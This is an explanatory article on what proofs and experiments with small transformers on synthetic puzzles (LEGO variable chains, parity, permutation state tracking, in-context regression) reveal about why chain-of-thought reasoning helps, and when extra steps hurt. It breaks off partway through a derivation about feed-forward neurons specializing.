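# What proofs about small transformers on synthetic puzzles show about chain-of-thought reasoning

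## What is a variable-retrieval puzzle, and why study reasoning with one?

A variable-retrieval puzzle is a short artificial text that defines some variables directly and others in terms of another variable, and the task is to work out the value of each. For example, `b = +a, c = −b, a = −1` is a complete puzzle. Researchers use these puzzles to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. They train a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, and try to prove what it learns from training. Nobody can yet prove this for a commercial model, which may have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers and be trained on trillions of tokens of text.

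### What a transformer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and single symbols such as `b` or `−` in a puzzle. It uses a learned table to turn each token into a vector (512 numbers in the original design), and every later step is arithmetic on vectors. The original design also adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text, which some of the puzzle models deliberately omit.

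Attention moves information from one position to another. At each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the vector there with a learned matrix. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ to get a score $s_{ij}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

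Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $o_i$ is the output. Attention returns a blend of all the values, weighted by how well their keys match, whereas a database lookup returns only the record whose key matches. If all scores are equal, the blend is a plain average; if one score is far above the rest, the output is almost exactly that value. In a model that generates text, a mask restricts each position to itself and earlier ones.

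The feed-forward layer then takes the vector $x$ at a single position and computes $W_2\max(0, W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where the matrices $W_1, W_2$ and the vectors $b_1, b_2$ are learned. Because it works on one position at a time, it can use information from elsewhere in the text only if attention has already brought it to that position. Attention and a feed-forward layer together make one block. Large models stack many blocks, but the theorems about reasoning puzzles usually concern models with just one.

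### How it learns, and how it writes

The last vector yields a probability for every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next and charges a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token: 0.69 if $p$ was one half, 0.01 if it was 0.99. Gradient descent then shifts all the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ fastest,

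$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

with a small step size $\eta$, and repeats. The path that the weights take, and the changes in behaviour that go with it, are the model's learning dynamics.

The model produces text by predicting a token, appending it to the input, and running again on the longer input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines chain of thought as this process, in which a function from strings to single tokens is applied repeatedly to its own growing output. The written steps serve as a memory because later steps can use attention to look up anything the model has already written.

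A model's input differs between training and use, and the difference matters for every result about reasoning. Under teacher forcing, the usual training method, the model receives the correct earlier steps and only has to predict the next one. In a rollout, it continues from its own earlier steps, including any errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics of language models often conflate the two. Their example of the familiar worry about accumulating errors is a model that gets each token wrong with probability 0.01. Over 200 tokens, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{200}$, a little over 0.86. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) uses the established name "exposure bias" for the mismatch between training and use that lets errors accumulate.

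The same arithmetic explains why steady progress on single steps can look like a sudden new ability in the many training curves that track only final answers. In *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026) find that final-answer accuracy on a puzzle with $L$ steps scales roughly as $\rho^L$, where $\rho$ is the accuracy of one step, with a correction for lucky recoveries. Without that correction, a model solving a 20-step puzzle gets the right final answer 12 percent of the time when $\rho=0.9$, 82 percent when $\rho=0.99$ and 98 percent when $\rho=0.999$.

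### The LEGO puzzle

*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) gave the variable puzzle its standard form. LEGO stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. A LEGO sentence is a set of clauses, each of which sets a variable equal to the result of an operation on a known value or another variable. The clauses form one unbranched chain but appear in shuffled order. In the simplest version, the only values are +1 and −1, and the only operations are plus, which leaves a value unchanged, and minus, which flips its sign.

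In the earlier example, `b = +a, c = −b, a = −1`, only the last clause states a value, so the solution starts with a = −1. The clause that builds on a is `b = +a`, so b is also −1. The clause that builds on b is `c = −b`, so c is +1. No clause builds on c, so the chain ends.

Each step has two parts: retrieving the right clause, then applying its operation. Retrieval depends on the variable names, not on the values. Applying the operation depends only on the sign and the current value, so the variables' names and the clause's position in the sentence don't matter. Zhang and colleagues made a related distinction between association, which links two occurrences of the same variable, and manipulation, which carries a value across a clause. They found attention patterns of both kinds in BERT, a language model from 2018, before training it on any LEGO sentences.

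Their networks, BERT and its relative ALBERT, read the whole sentence and labelled every variable in a single pass, without writing out steps. When trained from scratch, they tended to get the last variable in the chain right before most of the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the networks used a shortcut, since the last variable is easy to spot (it occurs only once) and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd. The example has two minus signs, in `c = −b` and `a = −1`, so c is +1. When the training setup encouraged this shortcut, the networks did markedly worse on variables in the middle of the chain whose values they had never had to predict in training, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that a network followed the chain.

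Yu Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, turned LEGO into a task with written steps. Predicate clauses link two variables by an operation (`b = +a`), and answer clauses state a variable's value (`a = −1`). The model receives all the predicate clauses and the first answer clause, and has to write the other answer clauses one by one (`b = −1`, then `c = +1`). The input lists the predicate clauses in chain order, but the model cannot use this order because it has no positional encoding.

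Suppose the model has just written `b = −1`. The context now holds four clauses, and the next step needs two of them, `c = −b` for the operation and `b = −1` for the current value. An untrained attention layer with all scores at zero puts a quarter of its weight on each clause. If training raises the scores of the two needed clauses to 5 and leaves the others at 0, softmax gives the needed ones 0.497 each and the others 0.003 each. This raises attention concentration, the share of attention on the clauses needed for the next step, from 50 percent to 99 percent.

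Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) give every clause five slots, three for the parts of a predicate and two for the parts of an answer, and leave blank the slots a clause does not use. Blending two clauses therefore does not scramble them. In the blend, the minus operation sits in one slot, the value −1 in another, and the new variable's name, c, in a third. The feed-forward layer then only has to copy the name and turn "minus applied to −1" into +1. With two operations and two values, there are only four such cases to learn.

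Without the variable names, the puzzle is an instance of state tracking: computing a final state by applying a given sequence of operations to a starting state. Call the starting state $y_0$ and the $k$-th operation $g_k$. Each operation turns the current state into the next,

$$y_k=g_k(y_{k-1}),$$

and after $L$ operations the chain ends at $y_L$. In the example $y_0=-1$, $g_1$ is plus, $g_2$ is minus, and the states run −1, −1, +1. The names serve only to mark which operation comes next. Following a chess game from its list of moves has the same form, and so does executing a computer program line by line. The operations need not be as tame as a change of sign. They can be all 120 ways of rearranging five objects, in which case the feed-forward layer has 600 cases to learn instead of four, and the task becomes, on a standard conjecture, too hard for a transformer of fixed depth that writes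 no steps.

### Relatives of the puzzle

Researchers still use LEGO. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) uses it to test models that learn one task after another, and notes that solving a LEGO sentence amounts to walking along a directed graph, with variables as points and clauses as arrows. Several other puzzles in this literature are also walks on graphs, and their designers have changed the graph or the training signal to isolate a particular difficulty.

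*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses trees. Going from a leaf up to the root is plain chaining, because every point has a single parent. To give the path from the root down to the leaf, the model must first write the upward path and then reverse it, so the puzzle also tests whether a network can learn when to switch from one stage of a task to the next. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph made of two separate chains. The model is given a starting point and must name the end of the chain that point is on. It earns a reward if its final answer is right, whatever steps it wrote before that. This isolates learning from an outcome reward, without anyone supplying the correct steps.

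Bachmann and Nagarajan built a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from the start and the goal at the end of one of them. The only real decision is which arm to enter, and it requires looking ahead. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct arm when it trains on every later step, so most of the training signal rewards merely following an arm.

Two other puzzles, parity and permutation composition, have no graph. In parity, the model must determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The answer depends on every relevant bit, but each step of a running tally needs only the previous tally and one new bit, so parity shows what a model gains by breaking one large computation into steps. Permutation composition, which Forner and colleagues use, is state tracking without variable names. The input lists the operations in order, and the next one needed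 is always the same number of positions back. Retrieval therefore depends only on position, and researchers can observe how it develops separately from the update rule.

### What the method buys and what it costs

Puzzles like this give researchers control. They know the correct algorithm in advance, so they can check whether the network follows it or gets the right answers some other way. Data are practically unlimited, since even the simplest LEGO puzzle has well over a billion distinct sentences once the chain reaches ten clauses. Researchers can also record every weight and gradient at each update. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that few other sciences can measure their subject so completely, and that the obstacle to understanding is complexity. It compares small solvable models to the hydrogen atom, which is simple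 enough to calculate and helps physicists know what to look for in harder cases.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, make a broader case for this kind of work, arguing that too much research examines finished models without asking how training produced their behaviour. For example, in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer to give the value of a variable in a 17-line program, where the chain of assignments could be up to four links long and sat among irrelevant chains. Accuracy stayed near 12 percent at first, while the model learned only that the answer is a number. It then jumped to 56 percent, mostly because the model favoured numbers from the first two lines, and much later rose above 99 percent as the model learned to trace the chain. The finished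 network still sent a number from line 1 to the output by a separate, earlier route. The training history explains this otherwise odd route by showing that the model built its general method on top of the old rule of thumb.

Forner and colleagues say that their constrained model does not represent a standard one-block transformer, let alone a full-scale one. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticizes theory more generally for often relying on stylized models and on limits where some quantity goes to infinity. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) provide direct evidence that this gap matters in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, where small transformers trained from scratch and large pretrained language models behaved differently on the same tasks. They conclude that a theory of language models has to account for the models' data and training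 as well as their architecture. A proof about a puzzle can establish that gradient descent can produce a certain mechanism, and under what conditions, but determining whether the same mechanism operates in a commercial model requires separate evidence.

### Can it, from how much data, and does it?

Theorems about transformers answer three different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

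Expressivity concerns what a network could compute with some choice of weights, whether or not training finds them. For LEGO with written steps, the worked step above is a sketch of suitable weights, which match the variable names and then look up the result in a table of four cases. More generally, Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without. But constructing weights by hand doesn't show that training will find them. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what a transformer can do in a single pass and found that, for this reason, predictions of difficulty held up much better than predictions of ease. In their tests, small transformers failed on parity even with the training examples, which suggests that the obstacle was optimization rather than a lack of suitable weights.

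Another question is how many examples a learner needs before a rule that fits them also works on new ones. There are billions of LEGO sentences but only four cases in the update rule, so a learner that looks for a rule to reuse at every step should need far fewer examples than one that memorizes whole sentences. Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work showing that when one fixed rule generates every step, the number of examples needed does not have to grow with the length of the chain. Such results generally assume that the learner can find a fitting rule, and do not show that gradient descent can find one.

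The remaining question is which weights gradient descent finds. It is the hardest to settle by proof, since the proof must track the weights from their starting values through every update. The two-chain puzzle shows why answering the other questions doesn't settle this one. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct one set of weights that makes the transformer step directly to the end of the chain, and another that makes it move back and forth along the same chain for arbitrarily long before reaching the end. Both can come arbitrarily close to a perfect reward. Expressivity results cover both, and more examples would not distinguish them because the reward depends only on the final answer, so finding out which one a trained model will resemble requires analysing the training.

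## Why does writing out steps make a task possible or cheaper to learn?

A transformer can solve the two-chain puzzle with or without following the chain, but on many other puzzles it has less choice. For some, a transformer of fixed depth almost certainly has no weights that produce the answer directly. For others, such weights exist, but gradient descent would need an enormous number of examples to find them. Sometimes the training data never include the start and end of the chain together. Writing out the steps can get around all three obstacles, though the evidence differs for each.

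### Computation that does not fit in one pass

Complexity theorists judge how well a problem splits into parallel work by looking at the circuits that can solve it. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work simultaneously, so depth measures how long a computation takes with enough processors. NC¹ and TC⁰ are classes of problems solvable by circuits whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length $n$, with a separate circuit allowed for each $n$. In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$. In TC⁰, the depth must stay constant, but gates may take any number of inputs and may include MAJORITY gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Every problem in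 TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer that answers without writing out steps can only solve problems in TC⁰. Each layer only adds, multiplies, divides and applies simple functions. If the numbers have only about $\log n$ digits, where $n$ is the input length, constant-depth circuits with MAJORITY gates can do this arithmetic. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole computation also has constant depth, and a longer input makes it wider without adding depth.

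The result depends somewhat on how the machine rounds its numbers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version in which rounding follows every addition, as it does on real hardware, but only for numbers with a fixed decimal point. If the number of digits is constant, the limit is tighter, because the transformer loses the equivalent of MAJORITY gates and cannot compute the parity of a long string.

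In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of school mathematics problems, arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, working modulo a prime so that every number is a single token. They prove that if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth can solve these problems without writing out steps only if its size grows faster than any power of the input length. If it writes out its working, one operation or one eliminated variable at a time, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, and their width doesn't need to grow with the problem.

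Writing out steps helps because the model's output is fed back in as input. Within a single pass, no later layer can use a result computed in the top layer, but once the model writes that result down, the first layer can use it in the next pass. Feng and colleagues describe this as an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of steps. Li and colleagues give a general construction that simulates any circuit by writing one token per gate. Each token's position encodes which gate comes next and where its inputs are, attention fetches the two input values, and the feed-forward layer computes the gate's output. They use this to explain why, in earlier work, a model prompted to write a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. The dots add steps but carry no intermediate result back to the input.

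The number of steps matters too. Li and colleagues show why about $\log n$ steps add little. If each step is one bit, there are only $n$ possible chains of $\log_2 n$ steps, so a parallel circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one. For an input of length 1,024, that is 1,024 chains of ten bits. If the chain is as long as the input, there are $2^{1024}$ possibilities, too many for this method. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of steps proportional to $n$ lets a transformer simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Both constructions use a slightly modified architecture.

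The standard example of a problem that seems to need written steps is state tracking with the 120 permutations of five objects, which form the group $S_5$. In the word problem for $S_5$, the input is a list of $n$ permutations, and the task is to decide whether applying them in order returns every object to its starting position. For example, the answer is yes if the list swaps the first two objects twice, but no if it includes one more swap.

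A parallel machine can do better than going through the list one by one. It can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,024. Since each round is a table lookup of fixed size, the problem lies in NC¹. Barrington's theorem, from 1986, shows that it is also as hard as anything in NC¹. The proof translates a circuit into a list of permutations. Each wire becomes a list that multiplies out to the identity (no change) if the wire carries 0, and to a fixed five-object cycle if it carries 1. For an AND gate with inputs represented by $\sigma$ and $\tau$, the translation is

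$$\sigma\,\tau\,\sigma^{-1}\tau^{-1}.$$

If either input is the identity, the product is the identity, and if neither is, the product is another five-object cycle, provided the cycles are well chosen. An AND gate makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $c\log_2 n$ becomes a list of about $4^{c\log_2 n}=n^{2c}$ permutations, which is still polynomial. A constant-depth solution to the word problem would therefore give a constant-depth solution to every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

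Li and colleagues conclude that a transformer can solve the $S_5$ word problem with about $n$ written steps but cannot solve it without intermediate steps, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Almost all complexity theorists expect that they do, but no one has proved it. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, describe the problem as only "believed" to lie outside TC⁰. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a more famous separation, VP ≠ VNP. That theorem is about circuits that add and multiply to build polynomials (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026), and it does not settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

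Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations from $S_5$. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, which is what guessing among five objects would give. Written steps also give the model extra labels during training, so an improvement might come from that information rather than from depth. To check, the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results at earlier positions without reading them back in. Only the models with a chain of thought solved the task well.

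None of this guarantees that training finds a procedure that keeps working on longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, current theory guarantees generalization to longer inputs only for written procedures that solve problems in TC⁰.

### A signal for training to follow

Computing power cannot fully explain why writing out steps helps, because steps also help on problems inside TC⁰. One of these is parity, which determines the last value in the simplest LEGO puzzle. A constant-depth circuit with MAJORITY gates can compute parity by counting.

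Most of the theory concerns a harder version called $k$-parity, in which the learner also has to find out which bits count. The input is a string of $d$ random bits. A secret set of $k$ positions stays the same throughout training and testing, and the label is the XOR of the bits at those positions: 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that $d=8$ and the secret positions are 1, 3, 6 and 7. For the input 10110100, the bits that count are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the label is 1. A tree of two-bit XORs breaks the computation into steps:

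$$x_9=x_1\oplus x_3=0,\qquad x_{10}=x_6\oplus x_7=1,\qquad x_{11}=x_9\oplus x_{10}=1.$$

A learner that sees only the input and the final label gets almost no guidance toward the four secret positions. No single bit or pair of bits helps predict the label. Even a learner that has found three of the positions predicts no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit flips the label half the time. Gradient descent works by small improvements, but here a nearly correct guess at the positions scores no better than a completely wrong one.

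The gradient makes this precise. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that XOR becomes multiplication, and let $p(x)$ be the true label and $f_\theta(x)$ the model's output. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(p-f_\theta)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[f_\theta\nabla f_\theta\big]-\mathbb E\big[p\,\nabla f_\theta\big].$$

Only the last term depends on the secret set. It measures how strongly the label correlates with the changes that the model can make to its output. But the labels for any two different secret sets are uncorrelated, like perpendicular directions in a space of very many dimensions, and no single vector can point substantially along more than a few of them. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) uses a bound from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017): the variance of the gradient across the possible secret sets is at most $F^2$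 divided by the number of sets, where $F$ limits the size of the model's own gradient. For 50 secret positions out of 100, there are about $10^{29}$ sets. The part of the gradient that depends on the secret is then typically around $3\times10^{-15}F$, while the usual 32-bit numbers carry only about seven significant digits.

Wies and colleagues (2023) proved that no gradient-based method can learn such parities in a polynomial number of updates if its gradients contain tiny errors chosen by an adversary. Kim and Suzuki point out that the proof needs this adversary and does not cover every kind of rounding. They extend the result to training on a finite sample, again with adversarial errors. The obstacle is the averaged gradient rather than a lack of information in the data, since Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, finds the secret set from a number of examples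 proportional to $d$.

Wies and colleagues also showed that recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one token at a time, learn parity in polynomial time if training includes the intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki prove the corresponding result for a one-layer transformer, which needs just one gradient update with teacher forcing. Their model only has to learn which bits to attend to, because a fixed feed-forward layer lets it multiply them. If attention averages two bits, each +1 or −1, the result is ±1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. The layer then maps ±1 to +1 and 0 to −1, which gives the product of the bits.

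Before training, attention spreads evenly over all $m$ earlier positions and outputs their average, $z$. Near zero the fixed layer behaves like $-1+cz^2$, and $z^2$ contains the product of every pair of earlier bits, each with a weight of order $1/m^2$. The correct next step is the product of one particular pair, so it correlates only with that pair's term, and the gradient favours those two positions. With 150 positions, $1/m^2$ is about $4\times10^{-5}$, which is small but easy for a computer to detect. Since every step in the tree supplies a gradient signal like this, one sufficiently large update can set the attention for all of them.

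Learning here depends heavily on teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier steps during training, because the model can learn later steps only if the earlier ones are right. Kim and Suzuki also prove a result without teacher forcing, where the model builds on its own intermediate outputs. The number of updates then grows logarithmically, but training needs additional data to check those outputs and a filter that blanks out whatever follows an uninformative output.

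In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count the examples needed for learning instead of the updates. Their steps form a running tally that takes in one secret bit at a time, so the example above would read 1, 0, 1, 1. They prove that a one-layer transformer has weights that compute parity without any steps, so expressivity can't explain why the steps help. But learning those weights takes a number of examples exponential in $k$ if the model has limited memory and makes a fixed number of passes over the data. With the running tally, learning takes a number of examples nearly proportional to the input length. The proof covers secret sets only slightly smaller than the whole input, and it assumes a simplified architecture and particular initial weights.

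The tally helps because each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one secret bit, so once the previous entry is known, that bit correlates strongly with the new one. In the proof, the feed-forward layer first picks up this correlation, then attention shifts almost entirely to the secret bit, and finally the feed-forward layer learns the correct output. Wen and colleagues call this concentration sparse attention, and they also saw it in ordinary GPT-2-style transformers. On strings of 30 bits, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with $k$ without steps and roughly linearly with them, and accuracy jumped as attention became sparse. More passes over the same data did help the models without steps, so the exponential growth need not hold for every way of training.

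These proofs greatly simplify training. Kim and Suzuki train only the attention layer, while Wen and colleagues analyze only three stages of updates. Ruiquan Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, train attention and a linear output layer together and analyze training until the loss approaches zero. They compare two tasks on strings of a's and b's. Parity check asks whether the number of b's is even. Even pairs asks whether the pairs "ab" and "ba" together occur an even number of times. This is no harder than parity check, because each such pair marks a switch between letters, so the number is even exactly when the first and last letters are the same. For example, "aabba" has two switches, and it starts and ends with a.

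A one-layer transformer learns even pairs directly. Attention grows quickly at first and makes the two kinds of string separable, then barely changes while the linear layer settles into a boundary between them. The model needs steps to solve parity check, but it doesn't have to train on them. Ruiquan Huang and colleagues (2025) show that a transformer trained only on even pairs solves parity check if it uses a shortened form of chain of thought. Solving even pairs means comparing a string's first and last letters, which amounts to taking their XOR. If the model adds each result to the end of the string and drops the first letter, repeated comparisons take in every letter. Huang and colleagues also prove that a model can learn parity check from written steps under teacher forcing, with even pairs added to the training loss for stability.

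*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that once a model has learned parity with steps, it may not have to keep writing them. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) gives a broader statistical argument for splitting tasks up. It treats a language task as a choice among many possible answers and finds that error grows as a power of the number of options, so a sequence of choices among fewer options can reduce the error substantially.

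Steps need not be symbols. Jianhao Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, give a transformer $n$ examples of a linear relationship, $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, and ask for the $d$ hidden numbers in $w$. The model has one attention layer without the softmax. If it has to answer at once, the best it can possibly do is a single step of gradient descent from zero,

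$$\hat w=\frac{1}{n+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

On average this leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the squared error, which more training cannot reduce. The fraction is about a third when there are twice as many examples ($n$) as unknowns ($d$).

With chain of thought, each written step is a new estimate of $w$, and the next step improves on it:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(w_t\cdot x_i-y_i\big)x_i .$$

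With enough steps, the model recovers $w$ almost exactly. Jianhao Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that training finds this procedure when the model learns from correct sequences of estimates. The proof uses gradient flow, the idealized limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and averages over unlimited data. Here the written steps guide training and also make up for a shortage of layers, since a deeper transformer could carry out several steps of gradient descent in one pass.

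### Facts that never appear together

In all of these tasks, the training data contain complete problems with their answers. Ordinary text is less complete. One document might link A to B and another B to C, without any document that mentions A and C together. Suppose A makes B 90 percent likely, and C is 80 percent likely if B is true and 10 percent likely if it is not. If A affects C only through B, then the probability of C given A is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73$. A model that predicts C directly from A has no examples to learn this from. If it writes down B first, it can use the two relationships that are in its training data.

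Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) proposed that chain of thought helps because training data are local in this way. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes their theory as the model moving through a network of related facts from what it has in context to the answer. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) drew on Prystawski et al.'s networks of linked variables to build a stricter test, FTCT ("Fragmented at Training, Chained at Testing").

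The facts in FTCT are letters with numerical values, linked by fixed operations. B might always be A plus 1, and C always B plus 2. Training texts contain only short fragments of a chain, mixed with unrelated letters that have random values, such as A=100, Z=3, B=101, H=1. In the test, the model must produce the whole chain, A=100, B=101, C=103, which never occurred in training. The prompt may include a few worked examples of the complete chain with other numbers.

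Yin and Wang trained small GPT-2-style transformers on chains of 5, 10 and 15 letters. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models almost never produced the right letters in the right order, although they computed the values correctly when given the correct chain so far. One worked example raised accuracy sharply, and further examples either didn't help or slightly reduced it. The models could therefore join fragments they had never seen together, but they needed the prompt to show them which ones to join. A LEGO puzzle with shuffled clauses requires more, because the model must find the route without help.

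The fragments had to be at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain, and the transformer needed at least two layers with two attention heads each, because a single layer could not copy the order of the letters from the example. Yin and Wang prove that a transformer has weights that carry out this procedure. Their evidence that training leads to it comes from experiments, whereas the training results for parity and regression are proved.

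### When more steps make things worse

Writing more steps can hurt unless the model applies a perfect rule each time. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) study the regression task when the rule is slightly wrong because the model learned it from a limited number of tasks. Their model is trained only to predict $w$ in one go, and afterwards it applies what it learned repeatedly, writing a new estimate each time. The training that Jianhao Huang and colleagues (2025) analyse instead includes correct sequences of steps and unlimited data.

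After $t$ steps the remaining error is

$$w-\hat w_t=\Big(I-\tfrac1\alpha A^{*}S\Big)^{t}w ,$$

where $A^*$ is the learned rule, $S$ comes from the examples in the prompt, and $\alpha$ is the number of those examples per unknown. Each step multiplies the error by the same matrix, so some parts of the error can shrink while others grow. As a simple illustration, take an error with two parts. One starts at 1 and halves with every step, and the other starts at 0.01 and grows by 20 percent. The total falls to 0.044 after seven steps, then starts to rise, and after 26 steps it is larger than it was at the beginning.

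Takanami and Pehlevan calculate what happens as the numbers of unknowns, prompt examples and training tasks grow large together. The outcome depends mainly on $\alpha$ and on $\tau$, the number of training tasks per unknown.

| Training tasks | Prompt examples | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below a critical number | Any | Error eventually grows (overthinking) |
| Exactly the critical number | More than one per unknown | Error falls slowly, as a power of the number of steps |
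| Above it | Fewer than one per unknown | Error levels off above zero (saturation) |
| Above it | More than one per unknown | Error falls exponentially to zero |

Saturation occurs because the prompt has too few examples to determine $w$. With half as many examples as unknowns, half of the squared error remains even with unlimited training tasks, and further reasoning cannot remove it.

The critical number of training tasks rises and then falls as the prompt gets longer. For noiseless training data, the formula gives 6 tasks per unknown when the prompt has half an example per unknown, about 38 when it has 1.1, and 3.5 when it has two. A model trained on ten tasks per unknown therefore levels off with the half-example prompt but overthinks with the 1.1-example one, so extra examples can make long reasoning worse. When a model overthinks, there is a best step at which to stop. Close to the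 critical number of tasks, halving the shortfall doubles the useful number of steps but reduces the best achievable error by only about 30 percent.

Part of this rests on a mathematical condition that Takanami and Pehlevan checked numerically but did not prove. They also ran experiments with fully trained attention layers, including ones with the usual softmax, on problems with 50 unknowns. Growth, levelling off and steady decline all appeared where the theory predicted, although the decline was slower with softmax. In all these experiments, each step revises an estimate of the same numbers, which is more like checking and correcting an answer than moving along a LEGO chain.

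Similarly, the accuracy of large reasoning models tends to rise with the length of the reasoning, peak and then fall, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that stopping at the first correct answer would beat letting the models finish, though doing this requires knowing the correct answer. A slightly wrong rule is one possible cause. Wu et al. suggest another in *When More Is Less*, where mistakes build up from step to step until they outweigh the benefit of dividing the task further. Both explanations predict a best length, so finding one in a real model does not show which is right.

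## How does training produce retrieval and the update rule?

Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier proofs about learning with a chain of thought build in the update rule by hand or make it nearly linear, so the network mainly has to learn which information to retrieve. Two analyses of state tracking follow a transformer's weights as it learns both retrieval and the update rule.

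The puzzle with plus and minus is too small to show this well, because many mistakes in it give the right answer by luck. A better example has six values, 0 to 5, and six operations, which add a number from 0 to 5 and start again at 0 after 5:

`b = a + 1, c = b + 3, a = 1`

The model should write `b = 2` and then `c = 5`. If it applies +3 to `a`, it gets 4, and if it applies +1 to `b`, it gets 3, so these mistakes are easy to tell apart.

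### One neuron for each case

Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) train the feed-forward layer first, on one-step puzzles such as `b = a + 1, a = 1`. The attention scores stay at zero during this stage, so the feed-forward layer receives an equal blend of the two clauses. Both clauses are relevant, so the blend contains everything the layer needs to produce the name b and the value 2.

The name is the easier part to learn. Whenever b is the right name to write, it is also in the first slot of the predicate clause, so every such puzzle strengthens the weight from "b in the first slot" to "write b". Training strengthens a weight between two different names only when they happen to occur together, which is rare if there are many names. The layer therefore learns to copy the name in the first slot.

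Computing the value takes more. A neuron in this layer forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a curved activation function. Each neuron serves one possible answer, so a neuron for 2 can only change the output score of 2. Let $V(g)$ be its weight on the operation $g$ and $V(y)$ its weight on the current value $y$. Because attention gives each clause a weight of one half, the neuron's response to the pair is

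$$V(g,y)=\tfrac12\big(V(g)+V(y)\big).$$

There are 36 pairs of operation and value, and six of them give the answer 2, such as +1 applied to 1, +0 applied to 2, and +4 applied to 4. At the end of training, each of the 36 pairs has exactly one neuron that responds to it.

The neurons specialize like this because of the shape of the activation function. Close to zero it behaves like $x^q$, where $q$ is a large even number, so its slope behaves like $x^{q-1}$. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to that slope. If $v$ is the neuron's total input for a pair, including the constant, then early in training

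$$v_{t+1}\approx v_t+\eta\,v_t^{\,q-1}.$$

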